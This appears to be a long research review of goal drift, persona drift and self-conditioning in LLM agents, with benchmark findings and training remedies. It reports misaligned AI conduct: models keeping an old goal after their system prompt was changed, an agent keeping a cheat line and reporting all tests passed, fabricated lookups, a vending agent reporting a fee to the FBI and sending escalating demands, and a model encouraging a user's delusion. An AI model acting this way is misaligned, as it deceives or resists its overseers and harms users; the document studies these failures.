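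They then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for the first 30 quarters, picked a run in which it had drifted towards green stocks, and had each newer model take over for ten more. The system prompt still said to maximise profit. Their score describes the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. One that leaves everything in cash scores 0.5. Unlike the cumulative score of Arike and colleagues, this one can return to zero, so it reflects recovery.

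Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had ignored the same kind of pressure when they started from scratch, continued the drift and generally made it worse. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B praises the fund's commitment to sustainability as if that had been its instruction. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did. In the models that kept drifting, having the text in the context was enough to sustain the drift, whoever wrote it, as with failed drafts.

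A harder version combined the takeover with goal switching. GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter green phase, then ten quarters in which it should have pursued profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten quarters. With a 16-quarter green phase, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also did.

Each of these takeovers starts from a run by one weak model, so they provide little evidence about what an agent does with its own record. Menon and colleagues tested that separately. They had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The same model continued for ten quarters with its own history in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of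 Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. In one run, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

This is direct evidence that a model's own past behavior can outweigh its current instructions. Menon and colleagues had also suspected that models follow their own messages more readily than other models' messages. This test doesn't show whether they do, because no model received another model's 15 quarters under the same edited prompt.

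Thinking helped Sonnet 4.5 a great deal here, and the comparison is cleaner than most because both versions are the same underlying model. Thinking did not reliably help elsewhere. In the 16-quarter takeover, it helped Gemini but not Sonnet. Knowing how well a model obeys its system prompt at the outset also doesn't help much to predict whether it will inherit drift. Qwen3-235B was the most obedient model outside the GPT-5 family when a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

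Some of the apparent drift came from ambiguous wording in the system prompt. The older prompt told the agent to use its whole quarterly budget but didn't mention stocks it already held. When Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying these counted too, GPT-5 mini went from recovering incompletely after a takeover to recovering consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. GPT-5 mini had either misinterpreted the goal or interpreted it in the way that required less selling.

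Another experiment tested whether these results hold outside finance, using a simulated emergency room in which the agent orders a queue of patients. The agent's goal was to put insured patients first, regardless of their condition, and the pressure against this goal came from news reports and patient deaths. Drift was measured as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Models recovered much better than in the finance task. After taking over from a run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. This may be entirely because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but each condition had only five runs. The task is also an odd test of reliability, since many people would prefer an agent that abandoned this goal.

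### Unsold stocks

In the 32-quarter takeover, most models spent their new money correctly but did not sell their inherited stocks. Whether this is goal drift depends on how we define a goal. Suppose an agent inherits 42 quarters' worth of green stocks, buys only profitable ones for ten quarters, and sells nothing. If every quarter's budget is the same and prices don't move, 42/52 of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks. The agent scores about 0.81, close to the maximum, even though all its purchases were correct.

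Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly covers old holdings and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings. But that shows only that the models were capable of selling. In one transcript from a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B states that profit is its sole objective and names two stocks as "prime candidates for sale", then keeps them because it has "no explicit sell orders". The model had not lost the goal or been talked out of it, and it recognized what the goal required, but it waited for permission it didn't need.

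Poor execution describes such cases better, though the empty-context test suggests that the history still contributes. The fund's owner gets the same result either way, but the remedy differs because this agent already knows its goal and a reminder would add no information. A benchmark could distinguish poor execution from goal drift by reporting new purchases and old holdings separately, as Arike and colleagues did, and by asking the agent what it is trying to do.

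Arike and colleagues also compared their agents' stated goals with their conduct. The two mostly matched, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal. After one long run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases of its instructions in detail and then explained that it had ended up "abandoning environmental constraints entirely". The emails had led it to abandon its goal even though it still remembered it.

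### Takeovers by models of late 2026

The models in these experiments are now about a year old or more. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested five much stronger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each took over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a test or written a false record. The five models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of its takeovers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%.

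The gap overstates the influence of the inherited text, because a takeover also requires the model to do more: find the misconduct, repair it and tell the team. But in 44 of the 56 coding takeovers that failed, the final code still contained the cheat, often after the model had noticed it. In one case, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line.

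When the new model was shown exactly what its predecessor had changed, an edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, but special-case code still survived in 16 of 24 instead of 22. Stronger models are therefore still affected by a predecessor's conduct, although here they mostly inherit a bad file and a reluctance to fix it, not a new objective. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) likewise found that a stronger coding model does better when it receives less of a weaker model's trajectory.

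### From instructions to character

An agent can keep its goal and still change in manner. Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character that a model's training or instructions established. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". They then went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and scored the reply automatically. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and gradually took up the other copy's instead.

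Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay causes the drift. A transformer weighs every earlier token when it produces the next one, and in a smaller model of the same family, the weight on the system prompt dropped at each change of turn. They concede that this shows only that the drop and the drift happen together. The repeated-token test by Arike and colleagues is some evidence against distance from the system prompt as the main cause, at least for goals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later work which found that personas also faded in other models, and that these models eventually returned to their default way of responding.

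The default character can slip too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. They averaged these for each role and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

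$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation for the default Assistant and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles. A reply's position along $v$ indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that point. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or birthplace, so the axis has some effect on behaviour and is not just a label for it.

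Lu and colleagues then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The drift came from messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress, or asked it to write in a particular voice. In one such conversation, Qwen3 32B told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

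The model's previous position may have had little to do with this apparent gradual drift. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. A more direct check would be to test whether adding the previous position improves the prediction. Their conclusion fits a case in which a user had Qwen3 32B play a dealer in insider information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the model returned to the Assistant range, then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

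That is a return after a disturbance, which the studies of model-specific conversational endpoints mostly did not test. It also means that the model's replies may affect its later behavior mainly through the user. For example, if a model flatters a user's theory, the user makes a stronger claim in the next message, and that message changes how the model behaves.

To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues set a floor on its position, which they call activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length one, they replace each activation $h$ with

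$$h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along the axis and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2. If the position is 6, nothing changes. For Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. That figure comes from prompts that deliberately assign a harmful role, however. For gradual drift the evidence is a few replayed conversations, in which capping did prevent the worst replies. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) adds that floors set in English do not transfer to other languages. None of the three models used extended thinking, and none was a leading model even then.

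### Persona drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions to study persona drift in agents at work. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the cautious assistant style. For example, after filler a model might say that it has no preferences, but after a real session it might say "Python".

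On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than with filler. Across the full set of sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards, and compaction made almost no difference. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect. This suggests that the shift happens because coding material in general puts some models into a different register, not because a model's own habits slowly accumulate.

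The size of the shift is also uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed even on its direction when Ding and colleagues averaged over sessions. Most of the 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so the experiment doesn't measure how far they drift on their own output. A September 2026 extension found large differences between newer models. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 somewhere in between.

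Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models in character, which seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' findings. But Lu and colleagues measured activations over at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues scored whether a model says it has preferences. When Ding and colleagues steered a model along one internal axis, its behavioural score did not recover, so the two methods may be measuring different things. Naming a favourite language is also a much milder form of drift than encouraging a delusion. A coding agent that does so may be more talkative than its developer wanted and still do exactly what its user asked.

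### Firm goals and correction

An agent that sticks to its goal is more useful on a long job because its user doesn't have to keep checking that it is still doing the job. Menon and colleagues point out that this could also be dangerous. If an agent has a harmful or deceptive aim, its tendency to drift from that aim over a long run gives some protection, which would be lost if the agent resisted drift. A drift-resistant agent may also be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct it or change its objective.

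Their goal-reversal experiment can serve as a small test of this. The researchers changed the system prompt, as a developer might after noticing that the original goal was wrong, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. This is drift when measured against the new prompt, even though the models remained perfectly consistent with the old one. The fund's owner would call it a failure to follow an instruction.

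GPT-5.1 ignored 30 quarters of emails, recovered from a bad inherited context, and adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed. An agent can therefore resist pressure and still accept correction, at least when it can tell them apart by where they appear in the context. An email that claims to come from the fund's management would be a harder case.

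## Evidence from agent benchmarks and long runs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the errors, the pressure or the history. Those experiments show that an agent's own record can mislead it. It is harder to find out how often this happens in ordinary work, because an ordinary run has no control run to compare it with.

### The comparison that would settle it

When an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, the decline alone doesn't show whether the cause is the mistakes visible in its context, the longer history, harder steps, or wrong totals saved on disk. Isolating the effect of the visible mistakes requires varying only those mistakes, as in the running-sum experiment. For the treasurer's agent, this means copying the ledger and inbox as they stand at receipt 60 and running the agent many times from that point, with its mistakes in the context in some runs and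 correct entries of the same length in others.

In the ALFWorld experiment by Wang and colleagues, inserted failures lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points more than neutral turns did. They also tested deleting failed turns that the agent had produced itself. Deleting the latest one raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. However, only runs with at least two failed actions could enter the second comparison, and in many of those the agent may already have been stuck in a loop. Deletion also shortens the context, which may explain some of the gain, and the experiment had no control that deleted harmless turns.

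The same paper reports how often five models' ALFWorld runs contained at least one failed action, and how those runs ended. Rereading failed actions can't have caused a run to go wrong if it had none, so these figures set an upper limit on how many runs could have gone wrong this way. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Runs with a failed action | Success with one | Success without | Share of failed runs that had one |
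|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 42.9% | 60.2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 33.3% | 80.5% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.3% | 20.6% | 41.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 8.2% | 40.1% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.1% | 27.8% | 78.1% | 92% |

For every model except Claude Sonnet 4, most failed runs contained no failed action. Failed actions must have caused a smaller share of failures than the share of failed runs that contained them, because some of those runs would have failed anyway. If failed actions caused the whole gap in success rate between runs with and without them, they would account for 19% of GPT-5.1's failures and 64% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The true figures are surely lower, since hard tasks produce more failed actions.

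The ceiling covers only errors that the environment reported, such as a malformed command or an impossible action. Searching the wrong cupboard is a valid move, but the record of that search may also mislead the agent.

### Annotated failures

Zhu and colleagues released annotated records of failed agent runs with their 2025 paper *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures*. The runs came from three benchmarks: ALFWorld, GAIA (questions for a general assistant, many of which require web research) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Sinha and colleagues checked the annotations by hand to count the failures that looked like self-conditioning. They searched for entries in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. These included cases where the agent's plan had become long or illogical because of earlier errors, where it misjudged its progress from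 its own earlier output, and where it blamed a failure on the wrong cause.

Sinha and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning. This is the most direct attempt to quantify the problem, but the estimates are uncertain because judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. The researchers concede this and offer it as a reason to prefer their running-sum experiment.

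An annotation also can't show what the agent would have done with a clean history. One WebShop entry describes an agent stuck in an endless loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier searches may have led it to keep searching the same way, or it may have had no better idea and would have searched just as badly with those attempts hidden. The estimate also covers only failed runs. If agents repeat their mistakes nearly as often in successful runs, repetition explains much less of the failure than these percentages suggest.

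The ALFWorld figure of 48% falls within the range in the table above, but that range is wide (7% to 92%), so a single figure for a benchmark may depend mainly on which models produced the runs.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

The best-known accounts of agents breaking down over a long run come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine. None of these tasks is difficult. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, though it can save notes. Most models did five runs.

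Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But its worst run finished at $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that derailed.

The derailments usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived. It ordered the machine to be filled and got an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one run concluded that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily demands for money, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing,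 and continued for about 1,300 messages.

The agent's first mistake, misreading a delivery date, didn't depend on any earlier error. Its later behavior looks more like an effect of rereading its own output. The original error message must soon have dropped out of the 30,000-token window, but the agent kept restating its conclusion, so the conclusion stayed in context. When the agent stopped using tools, the harness replied only with a fixed reminder to continue its mission, which added as little new information as a user who only ever says "hi".

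One run by Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover. It declared the business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, and it restocked and made some sales. The email that prompted this recovery was not the model's own output. But Backlund and Petersson didn't restart any run from the same day with the gloomy messages removed, so it is plausible but untested that rereading them contributed to the failures.

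Vending-Bench tested whether sales stopped because the context window was full. For each of nine models, it compared the average day the 30,000-token window filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, and the paper concludes that the growing length of the input can't be the whole explanation.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window filled, and the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. But a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause failure either. A model that sends few messages per simulated day will fill its window later and stop selling later, even if one doesn't cause the other. Two other observations are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days on average after its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with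 larger windows, but it also deteriorated with a window of only 10,000 tokens.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, describes the successor, Vending-Bench 2, as extending the simulation to a full year. It also says that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A model that makes far more money on the new version runs the business better, but its bank balance doesn't show whether it has stopped misreading deliveries or still misreads them and recovers.

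### Where failed runs first go wrong

If many failures start from a single early mistake, faults should be concentrated near the start of failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. Claude read each record in full and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the wrong answer or the end of the run typically came another two thirds of the run later. Of these original faults, 42% were bad decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

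Early faults are consistent with a trigger, but a constant hazard, in which faults occur at random at a steady rate, can also produce them. If that rate is high enough for about 98% of runs to contain at least one fault, half of the runs with faults will have their first one before the 18% mark. Failed runs also tend to continue while the agent is stuck, which makes the fault look earlier as a share of the run. Many of these runs were also short. The median in the larger group was nine steps, so the 18% mark falls in the second step.

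In 68 of the study's 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the fault. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

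These proportions don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, since a run in which the agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded from the sample. The labels are also uncertain. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. In one collection of 58 failed runs, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A benchmark that scores these answers as mistakes will overstate how often agents mislead themselves.

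Where errors start also depends on the task. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. On GAIA and on HotpotQA, which asks questions that draw on several documents, many first errors came at the first step, often because of a malformed tool call or a poor search strategy. In simulated customer service, the first error tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request, so no single hazard curve would fit both kinds of task.

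### Tasks that suddenly become too long

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Their benchmark, HORIZON, either inserts extra steps that no agent could skip or joins several tasks into one. They ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on all four kinds of task, as part of a collection of more than 3,100 runs.

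Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. It collapsed after very few additions on web tasks, but only after more additions on operating-system and database tasks. The robot tasks got much harder with almost any addition.

A constant error rate wouldn't produce such a sharp drop. An agent that completes 90% of single subtasks should still complete about 66% of tasks made of four. A sharp drop means either that the added subtasks are harder or that the agent gets worse at subtasks when there are more of them. Self-conditioning could cause the second, but so could a longer plan, a longer context, or an early instruction that the agent stops following. In Zhao's chains of sums, success on the first 24 steps fell when the task included 24 more, which shows that a longer task can hurt performance before the agent has made any mistakes.

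HORIZON also uses a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. Planning errors, memory limits and forgotten constraints made up a large part of them. The category closest to this topic, "history error accumulation", mixes two effects. It includes an agent that repeatedly clicks the same dead button, which could be self-conditioning. It also includes errors carried forward, such as a database table that lacks a filter and so inflates every later analysis based on it. Even with perfect labels, the size of this category would therefore not give the share of failures due to self-conditioning. Two people who labelled the same 40 failures reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

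### Clusters of errors, or one error that lasts

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This run contains a few mistakes if the repeated reports count as one, and more than 80 if each counts separately. Much of the evidence that errors cluster also depends on which way they are counted.

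Fan and colleagues found that 63% of steps in failed GAIA runs were wrong, compared with 12% in successful ones. They infer that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of one bad action. But their labelling rule also counts every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something independent, so one bad action followed by many dependent steps could produce the same percentages. The figures for successful runs are easier to interpret. Across the four benchmarks, 4% to 14% of steps in these runs were wrong, so agents often make mistakes and still reach the goal.

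Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured clustering more formally. At each step they compared the state of the world implied by the agent's record with the true state, and they called an unbroken stretch of large errors an avalanche. In simulated retail service, errors were more clustered and large avalanches more common than if errors had occurred independently at the same average rate. A two-state model, in which a run tends to stay for a while in the state it enters, matched the persistence of errors better.

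That is essentially the earlier recovery model, which contains no self-conditioning. A wrong belief that lasts for ten steps produces an avalanche even if the agent makes no other mistakes. To show that errors cause new errors, a study has to count only the new ones, as the running-sum experiment did by scoring each change in the total.

Some of Song and Cai's other results count against the idea that early errors usually compound. In ALFWorld, agents dropped wrong beliefs quickly, though they dropped correct ones quickly too. In the retail tasks, signs of early trouble predicted later failure only modestly. The probability that a failed run had shown more early trouble than a successful one was 0.616, compared with 0.5 by chance. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and adding early trouble to difficulty improved the prediction only slightly. If early mistakes were the main cause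 of later failures, the improvement should have been much larger.

By contrast, when the experimenters injected stress into a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse almost perfectly, at 0.979. Strong enough stress clearly makes these agents collapse, but it seems uncommon in ordinary retail runs.

### Longer time horizons

The length of task that agents can complete kept growing while researchers examined these failures. As Sinha and colleagues note, METR's 2025 analysis found that the 50% horizon on software tasks, measured in human working time, was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in early 2025 would extrapolate to about nine hours by the end of 2026. Chen and colleagues' survey of long tasks does not call the trend a law, because it is disputed whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether benchmark results carry over to messier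 work.

The growth shows that rereading their own output does not limit agents to some modest length. It is much weaker evidence of how agents behave after a mistake, because a newer model could be just as easily misled by its own mistakes but make fewer of them.

### Projects that ran for days

Two 2026 projects went far beyond the tasks in these benchmarks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Translating the original's roughly 535,000 lines also took 11 days.

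Both kinds of work can be checked automatically, which makes a large difference over a long task. If a proof consists of 10,000 small lemmas, an unchecked agent that gets each one right 99% of the time has practically no chance of getting them all right. With a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, an agent that gets a lemma right on just 30% of attempts will finish after about 33,000 attempts, and the proof will have no invalid steps. If failed attempts in the context lower the agent's success rate to 10%, it will need about 100,000 attempts, but the finished proof will be just as sound.

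The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that contextual drag and self-conditioning don't have to prevent success, even in a text so long that LeCun's formula would have made success seem unlikely. Both effects could still be large, because with a reliable check and enough patience, they make a project take more work without making it fail.

Proof assistants, compilers and tests check different things. A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people have to read the statement and its definitions, but those are far shorter than the proof. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes in how a program handles types and memory, but it would accept a program that adds up receipts incorrectly. Tests can catch that error, but only if somebody thought to write one for it, and an agent with access to the tests can change them. Chen and colleagues cite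 research which found that a substantial share of the reported solutions on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, reflected weak tests or leaked training data instead of a real fix. When an agent ports a program, the old program's behaviour can serve as a reference that doesn't depend on the agent's mistakes, because the old program existed before the agent started.

The vending-machine agents could also have checked their inventory again in the afternoon, and most of the research agents had evidence against their errors in their own records. They were free to ignore these checks, whereas an agent can't finish a formal proof by ignoring the proof assistant. Whether the work can continue without passing the check seems to matter, not just whether the agent can see a contradiction in its context.

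Other things helped too, and nobody has measured how much. When dozens of agents share a job, one agent's failed attempts need not enter the context of the others. Both projects also had a person in charge who could step in, so some of the recovery may have come from that person. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between the model and the software around it among the field's main open measurement problems. People are also more likely to publish an 11-day run if it succeeds. These two cases show what supervised agents can do when a machine can check the work, but they provide little evidence about how often such projects succeed, or about jobs like running a shop for a year, where no program can certify the result.

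The logs of such projects could be more useful than their headline results. A long formal proof or a large port probably leaves behind thousands of rejected attempts, each with a verdict that the agent couldn't influence. Researchers could restart a sample of the retries from the same files, with and without the rejected attempts in the context, and compare how many more tries the agent needs in each case.

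## Training models on their own outputs

If conditioning on its own mistakes causes a model to make new ones, one remedy is to train it on contexts that contain those mistakes. Scheduled sampling did this in 2015, but it paired a prefix from the model with a target from a different sequence.

A sound remedy trains the model on contexts it reaches itself, with a correct target for each. Suppose the treasurer's agent has reported a wrong total of £93 and then receives a receipt for £30. A good target would be a reply that gives the new total as £113 and says that the last one was £10 too high. A ledger without errors contains no such reply, so the target has to come from another source.

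| Method | Text before the target | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Real | The real next token |
| Scheduled sampling | Partly the model's own | The next token of the real text, whatever the model wrote |
| DAgger | The model's own | What an expert would do next |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own | A stronger model's probabilities for the next token |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own | A reward for the result |

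### Asking an expert

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues designed for a learner that can consult an expert. It works like this:

1. Train a first version of the learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the current version act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new version on the whole set.
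5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that does best on a validation test.

In step 2, the learner's own action determines which situation it faces next, but the training target is always the expert's answer to that situation. The mismatch in scheduled sampling therefore can't arise.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart drives at a fixed speed along a track floating in space. A learner trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often stayed there, much like an agent that keeps rerunning a failing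 command. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's answers then taught it how to get out.

A handwriting test is closer to language modelling because the program read each word letter by letter, using its previous prediction to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

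The method also comes with a guarantee. If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the task length $T$, at least one version $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)]\le\epsilon_N+O(1/T)$$

Here $d_{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of situations that this version reaches when it acts on its own, and $\ell$ is its error there. $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single candidate over the situations from all $N$ rounds. A low error in training therefore means a low error in use, which teacher forcing doesn't ensure. The total error then grows linearly with $T$ instead of with $T^2$, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks, so the result motivates using the method on language models but doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for them.

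Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate models, consulting an expert during training can't improve on log-loss training from recordings, even in easy problems. But they assume that some candidate matches the expert exactly. The kart's steering was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which surely couldn't reproduce a human's steering everywhere. A learner that can't match the expert everywhere benefits from data about the places where it will need to be accurate.

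The harder problem for text was finding an expert. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues considered it generally intractable to compute the best next word after whatever words a model had produced. A stronger language model can now serve as an approximate expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model starts a task and the expert model takes over partway through. For example, the treasurer's agent might get the total wrong on its third receipt, and the expert would continue from there. This is more efficient than pure DAgger because one run yields many expert turns that share a history. However, every turn after the handover follows the expert's own actions, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

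### A teacher that scores the student's text

On-policy distillation leaves the student in control for the whole text, while a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token. *SimOPD* (2026) gives the objective, which training minimises, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

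Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is the text the student generated before token $t$. The student comes first in the divergence, as Huszár recommended in 2015. The teacher provides the probabilities needed to compute it, which real text does not.

In the most common version, the teacher scores only the token that the student chose, which gives the reward

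$$r_t=\ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the reward is $\ln(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the reward is about 0.4. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the negative of the average reward equals the divergence at that position.

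The method is cheap because the small model does the writing and the large one only has to read the result once. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by a company that runs a model-training service, reproduces these figures from the technical report on Qwen3:

| Training | 2024 AIME maths problems | Graduate-level science questions | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
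| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computation, although someone first has to train the teacher. Thinking Machines used its own version to raise a model's score on the AIME problems from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It extrapolates that imitating the teacher's text would have required about two million. The teacher doesn't have to be a bigger model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run in which the teacher was a copy of the student after five steps of reinforcement learning, and the teacher's scores were the only training signal.

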